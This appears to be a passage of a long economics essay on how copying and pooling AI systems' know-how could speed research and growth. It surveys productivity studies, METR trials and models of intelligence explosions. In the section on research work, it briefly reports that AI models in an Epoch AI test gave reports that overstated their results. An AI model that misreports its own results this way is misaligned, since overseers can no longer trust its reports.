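Skill that an owner can copy is like a design in Romer's theory, so much more training is worth paying for. A course that costs $1 million and adds $100 a year to a worker's output would not be worth buying for one employee. If the trained worker could be copied 100,000 times, the course would pay for itself in about five weeks.

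Patel made the case for this advantage in January 2025, in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks people focus too much on how clever a single AI system might be and overlook what many of them could do together. A company could copy its best engineers, along with their judgement and tacit knowledge, or a whole team that had worked well. A central model could also send out specialised copies and later absorb what they learned through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or changes to its weights.

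Patel gives two reasons why such firms would innovate quickly, "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer", which are Ho's two options. He doesn't rank them, though he thinks history shows that population size is the key input. For knowledge transfer, he points to the benefits of gathering talented people in cities and top firms. The measured effect of cities is modest, but cities improve the flow of know-how only slightly, so their effect is a poor guide to that of perfect transfer.

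Patel was only 25% sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would work. The case for copying is much stronger than the case for merging. Companies already run many copies of one model, and all of them share what the model knew when its training ended. After that, the copies do different jobs and meet different problems, and unless someone merges what they learn, each copy has to learn the same lessons separately. Copying alone therefore brings a one-time gain with each new model, while merging would share knowledge permanently and could also make further progress easier.

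Even Patel expects copies to specialise in tacit knowledge and complex skills rather than each knowing everything, because these seem to take up more of a model's capacity than facts do. Trammell similarly questions how many workers have any use for everyone else's know-how. Copies of one model may also try similar things, so a million of them could search less widely than a million people who learned separately, much like the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

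### Learning on the job

Training already gives models some know-how that nobody has written down as rules. The builders of expert systems needed specialists to explain their judgement, whereas a modern model learns from examples of finished work, a little like Polanyi's pupil. But a model can learn this way only if the work leaves a record. In an interview with Patel, Ege Erdil said that many human skills have no good training data. He also described a Claude model that could probably have told a player how to get through a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, yet got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game.

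Learning after training is harder. In March 2025 Patel complained that he could not give models feedback that improved their work for his podcast over time. Training gave them broad knowledge, and they could learn more from the material they were given, but after each use they lost what they had learned from it.

Models can now learn much more within a single job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models succeed half the time at tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. A model can save what it learns as notes, which other copies can read in minutes. But notes are codified knowledge, so copies that share them still make Romer's round trip between know-how and text. They make it much faster than people do, but they lose whatever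 the text leaves out.

A developer can share the rest only by training the model on records of its work. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor, described doing this for a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company trained the model on which suggestions users accepted, and could release a new version and collect data for the next one in about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Each user benefited from what the model learned from the others. Patel gives the similar example of Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers.

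Suggesting edits is a narrow skill with immediate feedback. In other work, it may take years to find out whether a research plan was right, and a law firm's clients may not let anyone train a model on their files. So although systems of late 2026 can share trained skill perfectly and written lessons quickly, in most jobs unwritten lessons from experience spread only when a developer trains another version.

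### Spreading the best agents' methods

The best evidence that AI can pool people's know-how comes from customer support, where the work leaves an almost complete record. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents who answered questions about business software by text chat. A developer had trained an AI tool on the company's past conversations, including information about which agents were top performers. The tool suggested replies during each chat, and agents could use or ignore them. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it.

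Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The 2023 version of the paper put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

This is what we would expect if the tool passed on the best agents' methods, since those agents had little to gain from suggestions based on what they already did. Weaker agents' messages also became more like those of stronger agents after the tool arrived, which supports this explanation. Agents who had used the tool kept some of their improvement when the software was down, so they had learned something rather than just copied its replies. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which one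 agent seldom sees but the company as a whole sees often enough to train a model.

The tool was based on a general language model that could already write fluent English, which was useful to the many agents outside the United States. Part of the 15% gain could therefore come from better writing instead of the company's own know-how. The total is still close to the gain from conversations with colleagues in the call-centre trial.

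In both cases, the know-how came from people doing the same job. A tool's advice can do harm on problems it has not learned to handle. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study in which consultants' performance fell by about 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task it could not do well.

### Programmers who know more than the code records

Experienced programmers rely on knowledge that their projects do not record. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how much AI helps such programmers. The researchers, who work at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from their projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each of the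 246 tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI.

Developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted reductions of nearly 40%.

Unwritten knowledge was one of five likely causes of the lost time. One developer said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and made changes in the wrong place. Another knew that a strange-looking line of code had to stay because some users had old data, but found this kind of knowledge very hard to explain to a model. Developers also seemed to lose more time on tasks they already knew well. On unfamiliar tasks, AI could save them hours, and it once found a useful function in a developer's own project that he hadn't known existed. As in customer support, the people who gained most lacked knowledge that others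 had recorded.

The other likely causes had less to do with know-how. Developers overestimated the tools and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the projects were very large. Experts may also gain little because they are already fast, even if the AI lacks no know-how. Becker and colleagues had too few tasks to separate these explanations.

METR (2026) ran a second trial starting in August 2025 with newer tools. This table shows the change in time per task when developers could use AI.

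| Trial | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial probably understates the improvement. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have kept people away. METR thinks the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect, but that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026.

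If the returning developers really became faster, missing tacit knowledge was not a fixed barrier. Nobody is likely to have written down five years of it in a few months, so the newer tools were probably better at inferring it from the code, or developers had learned which tasks to give them.

### Research work

Research is harder to judge than programming because people often disagree about what counts as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the agents' results.

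METR found a similar gap in November 2026. In coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

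Epoch AI compared six recent models with its own employees in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

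In an earlier test, models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

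A lack of tacit skill could explain part of this. Two of the leading volunteers said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The public list contains only the successes, so a model that studies it may not learn which tempting ideas to avoid. Epoch AI's employees know what their colleagues consider a good report, and much of that knowledge is probably unwritten. The 17-point difference between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that real work uses skills that benchmarks don't measure.

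But several of the failures look more like poor self-assessment. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and a model that stops at its first attempt may still have the know-how to improve it. Training may be another cause. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A computer can't check the choice of a research question in the same way.

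One way to tell these explanations apart is to supply the missing knowledge and see whether the failure disappears. Epoch AI came close to doing this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Two models that had never seen the human method achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, and their reports overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. Knowing about the method was not enough, just as published papers were not enough for the laser builders. But the newer models may also have improved in other ways, so the test does not show how much the extra knowledge helped.

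Whichever explanation is right, copying a model also copies its weaknesses. One employee can write down missing local facts for every copy, but if the model lacks the judgement to choose a good question, ten thousand copies will lack it too, and their owner will need people to choose the questions. Anthropic's researchers still seem to work largely this way, using AI mainly as an assistant, though METR estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

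These results could soon be out of date. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Progress in ordinary work may be slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of tasks that AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

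### When juniors stop learning from seniors

AI could also disrupt how people pass know-how to one another. Junior lawyers, bankers and doctors do routine work partly because it lets them watch experienced colleagues. If AI does that work, firms benefit immediately, but fewer people may learn skills that nobody has written down.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models this risk. Each person spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert, and a novice who works beside an expert acquires exactly that expert's skill. Each active expert needs n novices, where n is more than one, so the best experts can train the whole next generation and the weakest train nobody. Average skill therefore rises every period, and output grows by a factor of

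n^θ

where θ measures how unequal experts' skills are.

Automation reduces n. In Ide's illustration, n falls from 1.7 to 1.2, θ is one half, and machines are twice as productive as novices at the work they take over. Output immediately rises by 68%. But the best experts now take fewer novices, so the other novices have to learn from weaker experts, and growth falls from 30% to 10% per period. After three periods, or 30 years if each lasts ten, output drops just below where it would have been without automation, even though every novice still has a job.

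These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Ide roughly estimated that automating entry-level work would reduce growth in US output per head by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. If growth would otherwise have been 2%, output per head after a century would be 5% to 29% lower than without the slowdown, before counting the immediate gain from automation.

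As in other models of pure copying, automation slows growth permanently only if better practices never run out. Otherwise, it would only delay progress. AI could also speed up growth if it saves experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices in total.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that the number of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while the number of older workers in them rose by 6% to 9%. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, rather than those where they mostly use it to assist them. In August 2026 the same economists reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

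Other studies of the United States and the United Kingdom also find fewer junior jobs where AI use is high, but results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, with no clear fall in total employment. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. In Denmark, many workers use chatbots, but economists have found little effect on earnings. Higher interest rates or a general slowdown in hiring could explain some of the declines, though the American studies try to adjust for such causes.

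None of this directly tests Ide's mechanism, which depends more on who trains novices than on how many have jobs. Ide notes that the employment studies do not yet follow displaced juniors to their next employers. In the customer-support study, novices learned faster with AI and kept some of what they learned, which is evidence in the other direction. AI could also preserve the know-how itself, in which case having fewer human experts would matter less for output. But models learn from records of skilled work, so a shortage of experts might leave later models with less to learn from.

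Pooling know-how through AI raised output per worker by about 15% within a few months in an occupation that suits it unusually well. If the whole economy had that gain once, the growth loss would cancel it after about 41 years under Ide's largest estimate and after nearly three centuries under the smallest. Patel expects a larger gain from AI workers that continually merge what they learn, but nobody has yet measured it.

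## Calibrated models of automated research

If AI systems could do research, a developer could copy them to add researchers far faster than any human population grows. Several models from 2026 estimate how much this would speed up progress. They mostly represent the number and capability of researchers, so they can include tacit knowledge only indirectly.

### How many researchers can work at once

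Trammell's answer to Ho relied on replication, which ensures that twice the inputs can make at least twice the goods. Replication doesn't guarantee the same for research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second team could repeat the first team's research, but a second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

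The Jones model allows for some duplication of effort through λ, but extra researchers always speed up progress. At λ = 0.75, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 32,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. If the work takes five week-long rounds, it takes five weeks with any number of engineers. A simulator that could test each change in an hour would reduce that to less than a day.

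Today's tools therefore put a ceiling on how much research effort people can use today, and better tools raise it. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If P is the most research effort that current tools can put to use, a simple version of the model is

growth rate of A = c × min(R, P)^λ × A^(−β).

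When R is below P, this is the Jones model. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the ceiling has, so historical records would contain little sign of a ceiling even if one exists.

The ceiling matters more once AI can do AI research. Better algorithms then let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

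- If P grows at least as fast as research effort, the standard models are right.
- If P grows faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research effort, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Sharing know-how could raise the ceiling. A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine those results. AI researchers can start with identical weights and the same background material, and can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects switching from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every six months and the ceiling doubles every year.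 A tenfold jump in the ceiling would then delay the point at which it limits progress by 3.3 years. If the number of researchers doubled every month instead, the delay would be less than four months.

Identical weights also make AI researchers less useful as a group, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with just Einstein and Niels Bohr. If the errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of 0.1, the average judgement of a million members is about as accurate as the average of ten independent people's judgements. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though they are much less varied at present.

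A developer who reached the ceiling could also use the extra computing power to run larger AIs instead of more copies. Trammell told Ho that one AI ten times larger would outproduce ten small ones. If that is right, models of automated research that only count researchers could be too pessimistic.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord finds another limit in the generation time, which is the time it takes one AI system to build the next. The usual equations treat this loop as continuous, so growth can reach infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation took three months, and successive generations improved the software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the software would be 1,024 times better after a year, but it would not become infinitely good by any date. Better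 sharing of know-how might shorten the planning between generations, but it would not make a training run finish sooner.

### Returns to AI software research

Most models of this loop hold the stock of computers fixed. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A, which here measures how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Putting R = C × A into the Jones equation, where C is computing power, gives

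growth rate of A = c × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

If the number of computers is fixed, better software has to drive the acceleration alone, and growth accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. In the whole economy, a ratio of about 0.3 could be enough, because growing output also pays for more machines and AI workers.

AI software may well meet this stricter condition. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares a new estimate with theirs and with others by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. The last column converts each estimate into the long-run effect of a tenfold increase in researchers, before any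 feedback.

| Estimate | Software | λ/β | Range | Gain in efficiency from ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 7 times |
| Tadepalli | AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 12 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 16 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 18 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 78 times |
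| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | none given | 1–4 | 10 to 10,000 times |

These gains are much larger than the twofold gain for the US economy, mainly because AI software improves so quickly. On Tadepalli's figures, a 12-fold gain in AI software equals about two years and eight months of ordinary progress, compared with 45 years for the economy's twofold gain.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also tend to measure research effort by counting staff, although AI companies' computing power has grown quickly too. If progress has depended heavily on running more experiments, these ratios overstate researchers' contribution, and copying researchers without adding computers would achieve less than the table implies.

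Ord points out that this loop is really a "labour explosion". AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous, but no cleverer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, let them become more capable as well. Progress in their model accelerates without any growth in computing power or human staff if

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1.

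They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

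Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was getting stronger but could not yet sustain itself.

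The margin is small compared with the uncertainty. If the return to research is 1.89, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold falls to 8% and the loop would already have met it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. If Claude had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, well below either threshold.

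In the same model, Ho's comparison can be stated as an exchange rate between the quality of AI researchers and their number. Estimates of how developers can trade off computing power between training and use imply that one extra index point is equivalent to 16% to 35% more copies. A tenfold increase in copies would be equivalent to about 8 to 15 points, so the 16-point improvement since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worth more than that. This exchange rate is very rough because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models. It also covers all improvements in capability, not only those in know-how.

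### Research tasks that AI cannot do

Tadepalli doubts that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In the Jones model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and has AI improve in two ways:

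share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

AI work per unit of computing power = c × A^η

Here μ and η measure how strongly better technology improves capability and efficiency. Growth accelerates only if both of these conditions hold:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

The first condition is that the supply of AI research labour grows fast enough. The second is that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough, and it is easier to meet when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is higher. Unlimited AI labour cannot make up for tasks that AI can't do, and automating more tasks is not enough if the same amount of computing power has to cover all of them.

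To calibrate the first condition, Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. For the second, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete. This length doubled every 131 days after 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Together, these figures give 3.45, so capability seems to be growing comfortably fast enough to meet its condition, while efficiency barely meets its own.

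Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

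The capability estimate is probably less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length. Tacit knowledge can make even a short task hard for AI, as some of the programmers in METR's first trial found. If such tasks remain, the share of tasks that only people can do will shrink more slowly than METR's measurements suggest.

By Tadepalli's formulas, if people always had to do 10% of research tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research capacity about 370-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the limit would be tenfold. Once AI labour is plentiful, recording people's know-how, or training AI on work that uses it, could therefore raise research capacity more than making more copies of the AI.

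The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a more efficient worker, which could understate the effect of exceptional judgement.

### Three ways to add know-how

Pooling tacit knowledge could enter these models as a higher λ, a higher ceiling or better judgement per researcher. To compare these three effects, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, a ratio of 1.2, and AI efficiency currently improves 2.5-fold a year. Automation then raises research effort 100-fold overnight, after which effort grows in proportion to efficiency. The table shows how long a further 100-fold gain in efficiency would take with a fixed number of computers.

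| Change from pooling | No ceiling | Ceiling at ten times today's research effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 4.9 years |
| λ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.6 months | 3.9 years |
| Ceiling rises tenfold | 3.0 months | 1.2 years |
| Each researcher's judgement doubles progress | 1.5 months | 2.5 years |

At today's pace, the same gain would take about five years. The times without a ceiling are almost certainly too short, because they allow no time for experiments to run, while a ceiling that never rises is too pessimistic. The differences between the columns are much larger than those within the first column, so a model without a ceiling can give a very misleading date even if its λ and β are right.

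A higher λ means that researchers duplicate less of one another's work, for example because they know what others have tried. The benefit grows with the number of researchers. Raising λ by 0.1 speeds up progress 1.6-fold when research effort is 100 times its old level, and fourfold when it is a million times. It can also turn fading growth into accelerating growth by pushing the ratio of λ to β above 1. With β at 0.65, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the ratio from 0.92 to 1.08.

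Raising the ceiling has no effect until researchers reach it. Once they do, raising it tenfold makes progress four times as fast at λ = 0.6, while adding researchers has no effect. If sharing raises the ceiling only once, further progress still depends on how fast people or AI systems improve the tools for working together.

Better judgement, which AI researchers often call research taste, includes knowing which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea. In the table, it helps equally with or without a ceiling, because researchers learn more from each experiment even when the project has no use for extra people. Without a ceiling, a fourfold improvement in judgement would help as much as having ten times as many researchers if λ = 0.6, and a twofold improvement would be enough if λ = 0.3. A single improvement brings every date forward but does not change whether growth accelerates.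 If judgement kept improving as AI improved, it could change that.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland use three imaginary companies to try to estimate the combined effect of the number, speed and quality of researchers. A normal AI company has 4,000 researchers. A slow company has the same total computing power but a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody better than the normal company's median researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company could match the slow one's progress in at most a tenth of the time it has. An automated company with fifty times the normal company's staff, each working fifty times faster and as good as the best humans, should then progress at least ten times faster than the normal one, and their best guess is 20 times.

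They account for crowding by lowering the parallelization exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 as the staff grows beyond 4,000. At 0.3, fifty times as many researchers make progress only 3.2 times as fast. If the separate effects multiply, greater speed and quality must supply the remaining factor of about six, so most of the gain in their example comes from what each researcher can do. They do not separate the effect of judgement from that of speed.

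The argument is useful for checking intuitions, but it is not a measurement. Losing good researchers could hurt a company more than gaining many would help, especially if it already has enough people to choose its experiments well. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this possibility but see no particular reason why the benefits of better labour should stop at today's level. They also assume that developers have solved the problem of AI researchers thinking too much alike.

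Judgement is also worth more in some fields than in others. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) relates the "marginal returns to intelligence" to the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. For instance, a drug company with an AI that picks better molecules still has to wait for clinical trials, whereas a software company can test an idea the same day.

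### Varying the number of agents

Trammell proposes to measure the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. One candidate problem is speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. If ten agents cut the training time by 1% in a day and a hundred cut it by 3%, λ would be about 0.5 over that range. If a thousand agents also cut it by only 3%, they would have reached the ceiling. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much such tools can raise the ceiling.

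The experiment has to separate two reasons why extra agents might achieve less. They may duplicate one another's work, or they may use up the easy improvements. A short test in which every group starts from the same program would reduce the second problem, though a very large group could still run out of easy ideas within a day.

METR's test of AI systems used a similar problem, but its headline results compare what models achieved with a given budget. A budget can pay for many agents at once or for one agent that works longer, so gains per dollar do not measure λ. The volunteers' 82 recorded improvements could provide another clue about λ. A larger group could have found them at the same time if most of them work in any order, but extra researchers would mostly have had to wait if each improvement depends on the one before.

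To answer Ho's question, researchers would need to vary how much the agents share as well as how many there are. They could compare ten agents that see all of one another's work with a hundred that work alone and a hundred that share everything. Sharing logs would test only the effect of codified knowledge, so another version could train the agents on one another's attempts between rounds. The students in Derex and Boyd's experiment found more when they shared less at first, so the fully connected agents would not necessarily do best.

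### From faster research to faster growth

A software explosion would not necessarily cause explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could improve rapidly at narrow tasks, where computers can check the answers, while progress on other work remained slow. The feedback loop in narrow tasks could also stall if AI can improve only some of the steps in a program. For example, if two necessary steps each use half of a program's computation, and AI can improve only one of them, the program can become at most twice as efficient.

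*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which each can raise the productivity of the others, while higher output funds more research. Together, these feedback loops can produce explosive growth even if none is strong enough to do so alone.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.3%. Growth in each sector alone would slow, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. But the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, which measures their combined strength, is 1.05, so growth in the two sectors together accelerates.

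In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite in the model within six years. This result depends on software research being fully automated from the start, so the six years do not include the time needed to automate it. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

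Sharing between organisations can have the same effect as links between sectors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research groups and finds that shared improvements can make progress accelerate across the whole field even when no group could achieve this alone. If two AI companies stand in for software and chips in the example above, with the same numbers, pooling their improvements could turn slowing progress into accelerating progress without adding researchers. Rising research difficulty could still end the acceleration later, and the length of each development cycle would limit its speed.

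Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach a much slower forecast by starting from the history of automation. People or machines can do each task in their model, but output depends on all the tasks, and they call the tasks that hold it back "weak links":

output = Z × [average of (task output)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Z is general productivity, and the average weights tasks by importance. Because σ is below 1, even unlimited output of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others. Machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people have, so automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, total factor productivity in American private business would have barely grown between then and 2023.

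In their forecast, automation of both production and research makes growth accelerate for at least 75 years, eventually to 5% a year or more. But output is only 4% higher by 2040 than under constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. Output follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep doing a few forever, even though the first case ends in an explosion and the second in slow growth.

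The January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's forecast is preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, and they expect the numbers to change. The larger uncertainty is whether AI will automate work at close to the historical pace. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already taken over all software research, which probably explains much of why they forecast an explosion in six years while Jones and Tonetti forecast a 19% gain in forty.

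Human know-how also matters because of weak links, an effect that models of AI software leave out. People do the tasks that limit output, so pooling what they know would improve those tasks. If wages are two-thirds of income, making people about 30% more productive would raise output per head by 19%, as much as accelerating growth adds over four decades in Jones and Tonetti's forecast. Pooling could bring that gain within a few years, but only once, whereas growth from automation would still be speeding up in 2060.
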